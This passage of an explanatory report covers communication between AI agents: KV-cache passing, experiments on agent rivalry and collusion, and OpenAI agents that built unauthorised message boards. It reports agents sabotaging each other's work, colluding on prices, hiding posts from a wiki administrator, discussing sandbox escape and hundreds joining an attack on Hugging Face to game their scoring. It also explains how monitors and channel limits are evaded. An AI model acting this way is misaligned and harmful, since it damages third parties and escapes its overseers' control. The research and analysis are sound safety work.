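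weight on token j = e^(q · k_j / √d) / sum of the same expression over all tokens

Here d is the length of each key. The layer then averages the values using these weights. To pass on a cache, the software places the sender's keys and values in front of the receiver's own, layer by layer. The receiver can then attend to the sender's text much as if it had read the text itself.

This normally works only between copies of the same model. Two models may have different numbers of layers or keys of different lengths. Even if the sizes match, separately trained models organise their numbers differently. If keys had just two numbers, for example, one model might mark names with the first and dates with the second, while the other did the reverse. A receiver looking for a name would then give most weight to the sender's dates. Some systems use a trained adapter to convert one model's cache into the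 other's format. Engineers also need access to both models' internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely provide.

### How much is in a cache?

Consider a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parts of a layer that keep separate keys and values) of dimension 128, and numbers of 16 bits. Each token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 16 bits = 1,048,576 bits = 128 KiB.

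The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, so its entry in the cache is 65,536 times as large as the token.

Most of that size is redundant, because the model calculates the cache from the text and a receiver with the same model could calculate it again. A 1,000-token text holds at most 16,000 bits and its cache takes up 125 MiB, but the cache can't reveal anything about the world that wasn't in the text. The same caution applies to Liu's comparison of about 15 bits for a token with more than 40,000 for a hidden state, because the hidden-state figure is raw capacity.

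A cache can still be more useful than a written message, because a message usually leaves out most of the sender's context. Sending a cache also avoids the time needed to write and process text, but the time saved depends on the speed of the connection. At 50 tokens a second, writing 200 tokens takes four seconds. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, used caches of about 279 MB per problem, which would take 0.22 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second and 22 seconds at 100 megabits per second. Passing caches is therefore most attractive inside one data centre. Brito and Baquero estimate that their cache system was faster than the text version when agents worked in parallel.

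Reported gains are hard to compare between systems. Liu notes that the studies use different models, hardware, context lengths and definitions of delay, and declines to rank their results.

### Does the receiver use the sender's thoughts?

One prominent system, LatentMAS, arranges copies of the same model in a line and passes the KV cache from each to the next. Its developers report accuracy 2.8% higher than with text across nine benchmarks, and credit the sender's "latent thoughts". In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested that explanation on the otherwise unchanged system by sometimes replacing the correct cache with one from a different question, with zeros, or with random numbers of similar size and spread.

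The receiver couldn't do the first task alone. The sender saw four facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word. The receiver saw one of the words and had to pick the matching name from four. The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-8B, in three runs of 500 questions.

| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 100% |
| Same format, but facts that couldn't answer the question | 23–25% |
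| From another question | 11–12% |
| Zeros | about 2% |

The receiver used the content of the cache. With irrelevant facts, it did about as well as guessing. With another question's cache, it did worse than guessing because it often followed the wrong facts, and about 64% of its answers matched the correct option for the other question. The contrast between correct and irrelevant facts held for five models from three families. However, the relay can lose information. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered only 84–86% of questions correctly with the correct cache, compared with nearly 100% when the researchers put the facts in the prompt.

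The results were very different on standard tests in mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver sees the whole question. With Qwen3 models, swapping in another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On the medical questions, the comparison with zeros splits into two parts:

correct cache − zeros = (correct − mismatched) + (mismatched − zeros)

14.7 points = 0.4 points + 14.3 points

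Receivers scored 14.7 points higher with the correct cache than with zeros, but nearly all of that difference remained when the cache was about a different question. A developer who compared the correct cache only with zeros might credit the whole difference to the sender's thoughts. Some of the difference may not be a benefit of communication, because zeros seem to disrupt the receiver as well as withhold information. On the invented facts, receivers given zeros were right only 2% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%.

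The audit doesn't rule out a small benefit from the correct cache. Cheng and colleagues chose 2.8 points as their limit because it matched the average gain that LatentMAS's developers claimed. But for the models and tests in the audit, the developers' figures range from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.3, all within that limit. One of the tests also showed a small advantage for the correct cache. Two of the benchmarks used questions from published training sets. The receiver might have memorised these questions and so needed less help with them.

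Cheng and colleagues applied the test with private facts to two other systems. KVComm, which passes only some layers, transferred part of the content. They detected no transfer of question-specific facts through C2C's released adapter, which connects different models. A channel can therefore carry many numbers and still fail to deliver what the receiver needs.

### Text and caches with an unreliable agent

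Brito and Baquero studied teams that did need to share information. Several specialists each received part of the evidence for a problem, and a coordinator had to combine the parts. Each specialist wrote a short statement, and in the cache version it also passed its full KV cache to the coordinator.

On 65 problems with Qwen3-4B, the cache version got 22 answers exactly right and the text version got 15. The statistical evidence for that difference is weak. It is stronger for F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers and rose from 0.369 with text to 0.486 with the cache. Removing an essential specialist changed 10 of 21 correct answers, so at least some answers depended on what that specialist passed on. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a cache matters when the receiver lacks the facts. Some of the gain may come from bandwidth, because a full cache includes evidence that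 a short statement has to leave out.

The researchers then made specialists unreliable. False written statements led the coordinator to some wrong answers, but changes to the cache could do far more damage. In the strongest test on the 65 problems, the number of exactly correct answers fell from 21 to 5. The written statements could still look plausible, so a checker that read only the statements missed the problem.

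Brito and Baquero also tried to inspect the caches. A check for unusually large numbers caught crude changes but missed those designed to keep a normal size. A trained detector did no better than throwing out the same number of caches at random. Detection is difficult partly because an honest specialist who saw evidence nobody else did may also have an unusual cache.

A digital seal worked better for detecting caches altered on the way. The software made a code from a secret key, the exact contents of the cache, the written statement and the sender's identity, and the coordinator checked the code on arrival. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. But it detects only changes made on the way, so a misleading cache will pass if the specialist itself produced and sealed it.

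### Keeping some text

Systems can also combine text with internal states. Liu recommends text where people need to check the work, such as final answers and justifications, and internal states for intermediate steps between closely linked agents. Other designs send a written message along with changes in the hidden states. In Brito and Baquero's system, every cache comes with a written statement that the team can fall back on. On 100 questions that required several pieces of evidence, the system scored 0.47 with the caches and 0.46 when the seal check failed and the coordinator used the written statement instead.

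The weak point is that nothing forces a statement to describe the cache sent with it, and the coordinator may rely on the cache alone. A team could check a sample of cases by running the coordinator with only the text and comparing the answers. Disagreement would show which decisions people can't explain from the text, though it wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, since the cache is supposed to add evidence. If the answers nearly always agreed, the team could drop the cache and lose little apart from speed.

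Agents that use shorthand could keep their terms but define each one in a shared glossary when they first use it. Each definition would use tokens only once, and people could then read thousands of later messages. Someone would still have to check that agents keep using the terms as defined.

### Does opacity let unwanted patterns last?

The worry about opaque channels is that people can't correct what they don't understand, so errors and bad habits stay in circulation. The earlier arithmetic of copying makes this more precise. Suppose each copy of an unwanted message leads on average to two more. Reviewers must then remove more than half of the copies before they spread, or the pattern will keep growing. If reviewers catch 90% of the copies they can read, the outcome depends on how many are opaque:

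new copies per message = 2 × (1 − 0.9 × readable share)

If 40% of messages are opaque, the result is 0.92 and the pattern dies out, but at 50% it is 1.1 and the pattern spreads. A modest loss of readability can therefore determine whether the pattern spreads, but only if people were already close to controlling it. If nobody removes messages, the number is 2 whether or not people can read them.

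The simulated towns illustrate this second case. Agents in the Mistral town repeated "the ledger remembers" about 5,000 times, even though the phrase is easy to understand and SmarterArticles describes the town's messages as broadly legible. The phrase may have been harmless or useful, so nobody had an obvious reason to step in, but people would also have no obvious reason to stop a harmful phrase they weren't looking for. No experiment has compared how long the same unwanted pattern lasts in readable and opaque channels with the same reviewers.

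Unreadable messages can also attract attention. Facebook's researchers noticed the drift in their chatbots' language because the messages looked wrong. If the bots had kept to fluent English and changed only what the words meant, the problem would have been harder to see. Agents can also deliberately hide signals in text that looks ordinary.

An opaque pattern does not necessarily spread more easily than a readable one. A phrase in English can pass to almost any language model, but a pattern in a KV cache can reach only compatible models. It is also lost when the software deletes the cache, unless an agent has already acted on it or written it down. Learned codes often work only between the agents that developed them. These limits could keep an unwanted pattern inside one system, but they would do little to stop it from spreading within that system if all the agents are copies of one model.

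Reading a message doesn't always reveal its effect. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, swapping the cache changed the receiver's answers even though its visible prompt stayed the same. In Brito and Baquero's experiment, the written statement could be sound while the cache misled the coordinator. Even when text is the only channel, its visible content may not explain what a model learns from it. For example, student models acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

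Swapping messages can detect influence that a reader would miss. If a receiver answers differently when it gets a message from another task, the original message mattered, whether it was a sentence, a learned symbol or a cache. The test doesn't reveal what the message means, so people still need a translation or a glossary to decide whether the influence was a problem. It also requires rerunning the receiver from the same starting point, which is easy with a benchmark question but difficult once an agent has sent an email or changed a file that others are using.

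## What do agents do when they are given no channel?

Agents that share a machine, a queue or a market can affect one another even if nobody has given them a way to send messages. For example, one agent deletes a file, and another finds it missing. The second agent doesn't know why the file is gone, and may not know that the first agent exists. Some agents in this position fight back, and others find a way to leave messages.

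### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one model had to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. All three could change the machine that ran the program, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 groups per model and watched each group for four hours.

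Three agents had conflicting instructions and overwrote one another's work. An agent whose work is overwritten could suspect a fault, a colleague with different instructions or an opponent. All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, so they sabotaged the other agents' work and protected their own. Each defensive step gave the other two agents more evidence of hostility.

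In some groups, one of the three agents settled the conflict by force, locking the other two out. In others, two agents gave up, or all three agreed on a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of groups reached a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and let them back in. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most groups either settled the conflict by force or never settled it.

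Agents need messages to arrange a truce, and many left them on the machine they were fighting over, as apologies and explanations in text files and in the notes that accompany code changes. Every group could have done this, so the differences between models can't be due to the medium. In several Mythos 5 groups, the agents settled the conflict with a performance contest and the losers abandoned their assignments, so a truce could still leave two users without what they had asked for. In one of these groups, the agent working in the language Rust had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust.

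Anthropic reports no groups whose members knew about each other from the start. Such groups would show how much of the fighting came from agents not knowing about each other and how much from their incompatible instructions.

### A flooded queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the programs sent 2.4 million requests and the queue accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

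This can happen without any hostility. Suppose the queue picks requests at random and ten agents each send one per second. Each agent gets 10% of the places. If one agent sends 30 per second instead, it gets 30/39, or 77%. Once all ten do the same, each is back at 10% and the queue has 30 times the traffic. An agent that then returned to one request per second would get 1/271 of the places, or 0.4%, so no agent benefits from cutting back alone.

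Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on a protocol, depending on their instructions, their motives and how readily the model cooperates. An agent would still be tempted to break the agreement because it would gain by doing so. Anthropic gives no results for the same queue with a forum, so the closest evidence comes from forums in other tasks.

### What agents did with a forum

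In one of those tasks, 45 agents with a shared forum and identical instructions searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 102,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw.

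Most of this advantage probably didn't come from talking. About half of the 266 flaws were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. Anthropic judges the two methods to be about equally efficient in the code that both searched. The agents with the forum did build tools and specialise in different kinds of flaw. They could also choose where to look, which the independent agents couldn't do.

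A forum helped less when agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, with a forum and a shared store of code. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 got most of its changes accepted while working on shared files. Assigning roles or naming one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

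Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. When 30 agents started together in an early version of the game experiment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. A forum does little to prevent a clash that happens before anyone has posted.

Taking a channel away doesn't necessarily stop coordination either. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public list of offers, where each price could signal to every competitor. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. But matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because fierce competition would also push sellers with equal costs to the same price. Prices that stay well above cost are a clearer sign.

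### How a note became a message board

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a channel for themselves out of Artifactory, a store from which they could install software packages. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to it but did not intend them to communicate. OpenAI tells the history in a technical report published that August:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task leaves a stray file in the store |
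| May 12 | Another agent leaves a note asking for a protein database file it can't reach |
| May 13 | Other agents begin to find such notes and add their own |
| June 27 | Staff trace unusual activity to the board but let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use makes the store unavailable, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 8 | Agents in new runs start posting again, now in the names of directories |

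The stray file of May 8 wasn't a message. OpenAI found other cases in training where an agent wrote something down as a memory aid or a test, and a later agent took it as a sign that others were present. A channel can therefore start even if the first writer doesn't mean to communicate. The shared login gave the agents access to the board, so they didn't have to break into anything.

The agents that rebuilt the board in July were new runs, and OpenAI had replaced the store with an empty one. They probably rebuilt the board out of a habit from training. OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the July activity had trained while the first board was in use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face hack*, calls the agents persistent for rebuilding the board, which could wrongly suggest that the same agents were still running.

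Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the second board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone.

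On the evening of July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and used a directory name to ask for ideas, which started a message board. It didn't know that other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the new board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so word of mouth doesn't explain all of the growth. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board.

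### Messages in directory names

The first message on the main board was

zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA

This directory name gives the sender, the task and the problem, and then asks for ideas. Directory names have little room, so agents shortened their messages to fit. Other agents often seemed to understand these labels at once, even when they looked too brief to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the readers were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents in Emergence's simulated towns also developed terms that puzzled outsiders, but they had days of shared history.

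Other habits made up for functions the store lacked. The tool for reading the directory listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so agents could put an entry at the top by starting its name with "zz". The store had no way to address a message or link a reply to it, so agents wrote the recipient's name into the label and often ended with the exact tag to use in a reply. By July 13, they had posted 24,778 messages to named recipients.

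Agents got around the tight limit on message length by cutting each long file into pieces and using a separate directory name for each piece. In the week to July 13, 5,161 files took up 972,978 entries, or about 189 per file, which left the board very crowded.

Crowding led the agents to create mailboxes. By the evening of July 9, the list of entries was already 14 MB long. At four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, far more than the 200,000-token context that limited the agents playing Mafia. One agent created a directory for its own mail and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. It tried to write to a partner's mailbox, but the partner hadn't made one, so it went back to posting on the main board. Other agents slowly adopted the convention, and by July 13 they had sent about 19,500 messages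 through mailboxes.

Anyone could also post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### HOLD, VETO and an agent that gave out work

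Agents on the board shared files and tools, and they could easily damage one another's work. To prevent this, they developed a small set of terms. They called the agent responsible for a file or project its "owner", and they wrote HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call for a halt. Wijk and colleagues counted 3,810 messages about coordination up to July 13.

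These norms sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the plan. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent and agreed to hold off on writing.

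But nothing in the store enforced the norms. One agent noted that many others were ignoring a HOLD, but kept obeying it itself. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. The others hardly had time to read the message, and a veto rule protects a group only if its members see proposals in time.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computation budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments. Nobody had given it any authority, so it probably became influential because it had the notes and the time to act on them. Some agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others.

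But the board never had a single leader. This agent sent about a fifth of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic appointed a chief executive in advance, which had little effect. The two tasks are too different for us to tell whether an emergent leader does better than an appointed one.

### How most of the board joined an attack

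On July 11, agents from the board began to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most hoped to find out how ExploitGym would score their answers. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one agent reported a way in and another confirmed it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. About 700 agents took part in total.

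The 90% doesn't represent 480 independent decisions, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, they had similar tasks, and they were reading the same posts. Anthropic's experiments show how similar the choices of such copies can be.

Orders seem to explain only part of the stampede. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them, a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

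Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join. Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. When one agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset, it asked the others to approve or veto the plan, and ethical concerns stopped it.

The agents were interested in scoring because they shared a false belief. They already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Agents did use the board to correct some other mistakes. When some blamed the unexplained restarts of their machines on a lack of memory, others posted counterexamples and the theory lost support. The belief about scoring was much harder to test, because an agent stops running once it has submitted its answer.

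Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may contain errors. Most of the thousand or so transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second model involved in the attack. They suspect that these agents may have exaggerated how well the board was coordinated. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motives.

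### A wiki in Germany

Other OpenAI agents used a public board called DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German site for software developers. It had received only about ten edits in the previous 20 years (Lacsina, *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*) when automated accounts began to fill it with pages on May 11, 2026. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the discovery to the independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

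The researchers attributed the accounts to OpenAI because about half had names that seemed to refer to the company and because server data also suggested this. OpenAI had not confirmed the attribution when Lacsina wrote on September 4. It later did so on X but did not comment on the details, as the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. The confirmation settles whose agents they were, but the account of what the agents did still depends on the researchers, who acknowledge gaps in it.

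The agents had to research questions on the web in several rounds, with far less time from the second round on. They were supposed only to read web pages, but they used a wiki to share answers and to tell each other which questions might come next. Some agents received questions that others had already answered, so a note with the answer could replace a whole search.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts about 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. That is about five messages per name, compared with more than 50 per agent on the ExploitGym board. An agent on the wiki could have used several names, so the real gap may be smaller. Short, timed tasks also leave less time for a long exchange than runs that last for days.

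The wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam. For five days he deleted about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. When agents noticed that he was deleting in alphabetical order, they gave some pages names that began with "ZZZ", which put those pages last in line for deletion. On the ExploitGym board, "zz" had put messages where readers would see them first.

According to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, the agents also moved to other pages once the deletions started. The researchers infer that OpenAI stepped in, because they found visits from the company's side on June 21 and a sharp fall in activity the next day. Editing the wiki has required a password since early September.

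Volunteers have since found more sites. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and over 100 messages on text-sharing sites about one task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the search was still turning up new sites. Researchers linked these sites to the same group of agents, but OpenAI's confirmation was about the wiki.

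### Need, shared tasks and time

The boards have enough in common to suggest why agents build channels, though none was a controlled test. Need seems important. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others:

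(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with impossible tasks also work longer, which gives them more time to find a board. OpenAI reports that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. To separate the effects of need and time, researchers would have to give agents the same number of hours on solvable and unsolvable tasks. In the wiki case, a tight deadline was apparently enough, even without an impossible task.

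Agents that share tasks have a reason to read each other's notes. On the ExploitGym board, agents with identical tasks formed teams, and on the wiki, agents received questions that others had already answered. But agents working on the same thing don't always share a goal. Anthropic's three translators worked on the same program and began by sabotaging one another.

Notes also have to last until someone finds them. The request of May 12 could reach agents the next day because the store kept it, though its author may have stopped running by then. On the later board, agents sometimes saved notes so they could recover them after a restart. A store that hid each agent's files from the others, or deleted them after every run, might have prevented this. No one has compared the two kinds of store using the same agents and tasks.

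Training complicates all of these explanations. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to cases where the tool was switched off. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became much more common. The agents of July 2026 had therefore probably learned to look for partners. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also built improvised boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's training.

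The blogger snats tried to reproduce it in a small public experiment, described in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Five GPT-5.6 agents were given a shared directory, a limited supply of tokens and the goal of living as long as possible. In one run, the agents raced to empty a common pool of tokens, but later left each other notes and tried to cooperate. In another, every message went into a single file under a readable name, and they took tokens from each other and openly discussed ganging up on others.

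The second run also started each agent with 2,000 tokens instead of 5,000, so the difference may be due to scarcity, the single file or the names. More importantly, snats supplied the directory and told the agents to leave notes in it. The experiment shows that agents given a channel may cooperate or steal, but it doesn't show that they would have created one themselves.

OpenAI believes that communication between agents is not inherently a problem but can create risk. The truces in Anthropic's research support the first half of that view, since agents that explained themselves could stop fighting. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to create communication systems more often, and thinks these systems could make it easier for the agents to develop misaligned goals of their own.

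Many agents on the ExploitGym board were looking for a way to cheat before they found each other. The board gave them more ways to pursue that aim but didn't create it. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what Clark fears, because hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join it after reading posts from a few.

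## Can behaviour be steered through the channel instead of the content?

OpenAI's agents used directory names as messages. A rule about wording would probably not have covered those names, but separate storage for each agent might have kept the messages from reaching anyone. Changing the channel may also fail, as it did when new agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI took it offline.

The argument for steering agents through the channel has four premises:

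1. Rules about content can't foresee every message.
2. A channel setting acts on all messages, including those nobody foresaw.
3. Developers can predict a setting's effects well enough to use it.
4. Agents keep to the channel that developers give them.

Together these would mean that developers can steer agents without knowing what the agents will say. None of the four holds without qualification.

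### Messages that nobody foresaw

Simple filters that look for forbidden words miss a lot. The lists of numbers that gave student models a preference for cats would pass any filter for animal names, and trained agents can keep using ordinary words while changing the words' meanings. Developers can instead give a language model a principle, such as "block messages that help an agent exceed its task", and have it judge every message. Such a monitor can catch a request even when its wording is new.

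A monitor still makes mistakes, and these matter more when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 90 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones, so people have to check about 23 messages for each harmful one they find. A monitor that reads text also can't check a message sent as a KV cache.

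So content rules catch much more than a list of words would, but some messages will get past them. Channel settings can also make the monitor more useful. If a posting budget halves the traffic, people have about half as many false alarms to check.

### A limit that also blocks useful messages

A limit enforced by software covers every message in the channel, but agents may adapt in ways that defeat its purpose. The ExploitGym agents, for example, got around the length limit on directory names by cutting long files into pieces. A length limit therefore also needs a limit on the number of posts, which has to apply to each operator because one operator may have dozens of accounts.

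The more serious objection is that a limit applied regardless of content also blocks useful messages. Suppose each copy of a false rumour leads on average to 1.6 more, and each copy of the correction leads to 1.4. Halving the number of readers of each message lowers these figures to 0.8 and 0.7, so both messages die out. If the rumour had already reached most agents before the change, the limit would mainly stop the correction from reaching them.

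A limit can still favour useful messages if it makes senders choose. Imagine an agent that has ten things it could post, one of which is useful to others. With no limit it posts all ten, and 10% of what readers see is useful. With a budget of three, the result depends on how the agent chooses:

| How the agent chooses | Chance that the useful post appears | Useful share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30% | 10% |
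| Ranks the useful post in its top three 80% of the time | 80% | 27% |

How much the budget helps depends on how well the sender picks out the useful posts. This fits the Mafia games, where the software picked statements at random and limited talk didn't clearly help. A budget also works better in a team with a common goal than among rivals, because a rival will use its three posts to benefit itself.

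Developers can reduce the damage to urgent messages without reading them. For example, they could give each agent one alarm a week that goes to everyone at once. An agent could still waste its alarm on something trivial, but would then have none left until the next week.

### How predictable are the effects?

Kim and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether developers can predict what a structure will do. They fitted a statistical model to their 260 configurations and checked it on configurations they had left out. The model explained 37% of the variation in scores, so it is a poor guide to how well a given team will do. But it picked the best of five structures for 87% of the held-out configurations. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, although always picking the most frequent winner would probably do better.

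Rankings may be enough for a developer who only has to choose between structures, but they can go out of date. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A stronger model can therefore turn a helpful channel into a harmful one, even if the channel's settings stay the same.

Some effects also reverse when the network or the model changes, as the effects of longer memories and fixed partners did in the naming game. Changing the bandwidth is an unreliable way to steer agents that have to develop their own code, because they may never find one that fits the channel.

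Developers can test how their own agents behave under different channel settings before choosing one, as Baumann and Starnini did with some success for agents that share posts. But this takes many queries, and developers would have to repeat the tests for each new model. The effects of instructions can't be reliably predicted either, as Anthropic found when it appointed an AI chief executive to little effect.

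### When agents leave the channel

The weakest premise is that agents will keep to the channel they are given, since some agents improvised their own boards and the sellers signalled through public prices. A strict limit on the channel could push more messages elsewhere, because an agent that can't post a warning on the official board has more reason to leave it in a shared folder.

Developers can close many of these routes by separating the agents' storage and preventing access meant for reading from allowing writing. They can also offer an official channel good enough that agents have little need for another. Nobody has shown that this works, and the official tool that OpenAI's agents trained with may have taught them to look for partners.

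Channel settings are therefore most promising where developers control everything the agents can write to. Even there, a drop in posts on the official channel doesn't show that a setting worked, because the agents may have moved their messages elsewhere. For example, a posting budget might remove 300 posts a day from a board while 300 new notes appear in shared folders.

### Letting software choose the links

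Developers can also let software work out who should talk to whom. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed that many messages add nothing. When they connected four GPT-3.5 agents and removed 10% to 30% of the links at random, accuracy on a general-knowledge test rose by up to 2.83%.

Their method, AgentPrune, removes links more selectively. It covers links within a round of discussion and links that carry messages into the next round:

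1. The software gives every link a strength, which serves as the probability of using it.
2. It draws several networks according to these probabilities, and the agents answer questions in each.
3. It strengthens the links in networks that scored well.
4. A penalty favours simple patterns of links over complicated ones.
5. After a few rounds or questions, the software keeps the strongest links, deletes the rest and leaves the network fixed.

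The third step follows the rule

change in strengths ∝ average of [score × gradient of log(probability of the network)],

where the gradient shows how to change the strengths to make that network more likely. Nobody has to say which messages are useful, but someone has to score the answers.

The researchers added AgentPrune to two existing systems, AutoGen and GPTSwarm, each with five GPT-4 agents. In AutoGen, a lead agent typically directs the others, and GPTSwarm already optimises its own links.

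| System and test | Score before | Score after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, general knowledge | 82.13 | 82.78 | $7.54 | $6.09 |
| AutoGen, programming | 85.41 | 86.65 | $8.83 | $7.34 |
| AutoGen, school mathematics | 90.06 | 92.85 | $73.21 | $59.60 |
| GPTSwarm, general knowledge | 83.98 | 83.05 | $47.60 | $23.05 |
| GPTSwarm, programming | 84.49 | 84.96 | $57.49 | $29.80 |
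| GPTSwarm, school mathematics | 89.74 | 90.58 | $234.76 | $57.17 |

The token savings are clearer than the accuracy gains. Elsewhere the paper gives GPTSwarm's programming score as 88.49, which would turn the table's small gain into a loss. The paper also reports that AgentPrune cut prompt tokens by 28.1% to 72.8%, but the paper's token counts imply cuts of 12% to 75%.

AgentPrune can also limit the influence of a bad agent. When the researchers tampered with agents' instructions, accuracy on general knowledge fell from 83.1% to 78.4% in a fully connected team, but only from 84.7% to 83.9% in a pruned one. This is some of the best evidence that a channel setting can protect a team without anyone reading the messages.

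Whereas AgentPrune fixes one network for a whole set of questions, *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) draws a new one for each question. It turns the question and each agent's model, role and tools into lists of numbers, then adds the question to the network as an extra point connected to every agent. Starting from a simple chain, a neural network estimates how useful each link would be, and a further step removes most of the weak ones. The researchers trained G-Designer on 40 or 80 questions, again by rewarding networks that led to good answers. For an easy programming task, it kept only two of the five agents, one to design the algorithm and one to write it.

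Teams of GPT-4 agents using G-Designer averaged 89.84% over six tests, compared with 81.65% for a single GPT-4. Part of that gap comes from asking more than once, since a single GPT-4 that wrote several detailed solutions and took the most common answer reached 85.35%.

Removing the question from G-Designer's network lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 84.5% to 81.3%, slightly below a single agent's 82.1%. Removing the pressure towards fewer links lowered it only to 84.1%. G-Designer's advantage therefore seems to depend on information about the task. Unlike a length limit, the method uses some content, namely the question and the agents' roles, but it doesn't use the agents' messages.

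Later methods adapt in other ways. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) removes agents as well as links, and *TodyComm* (2026) changes the links in every round, partly to respond when agents turn against the team. According to *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several recent systems choose links separately for each query.

Most of these systems learn by rewarding a network whenever it gets a right answer. If a question is so easy that every network answers it correctly, the software strengthens whichever links it happened to draw. *Graph-GRPO* (2026) avoids this by comparing each network with others on the same question, so a network gains nothing when all of them succeed.

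All these methods steer agents towards a higher score, which may not be what developers want. If agents can pass a test by cheating, the software would strengthen links that help them cheat. Open-ended work may have no reliable score to learn from.

### Typed messages and agent protocols

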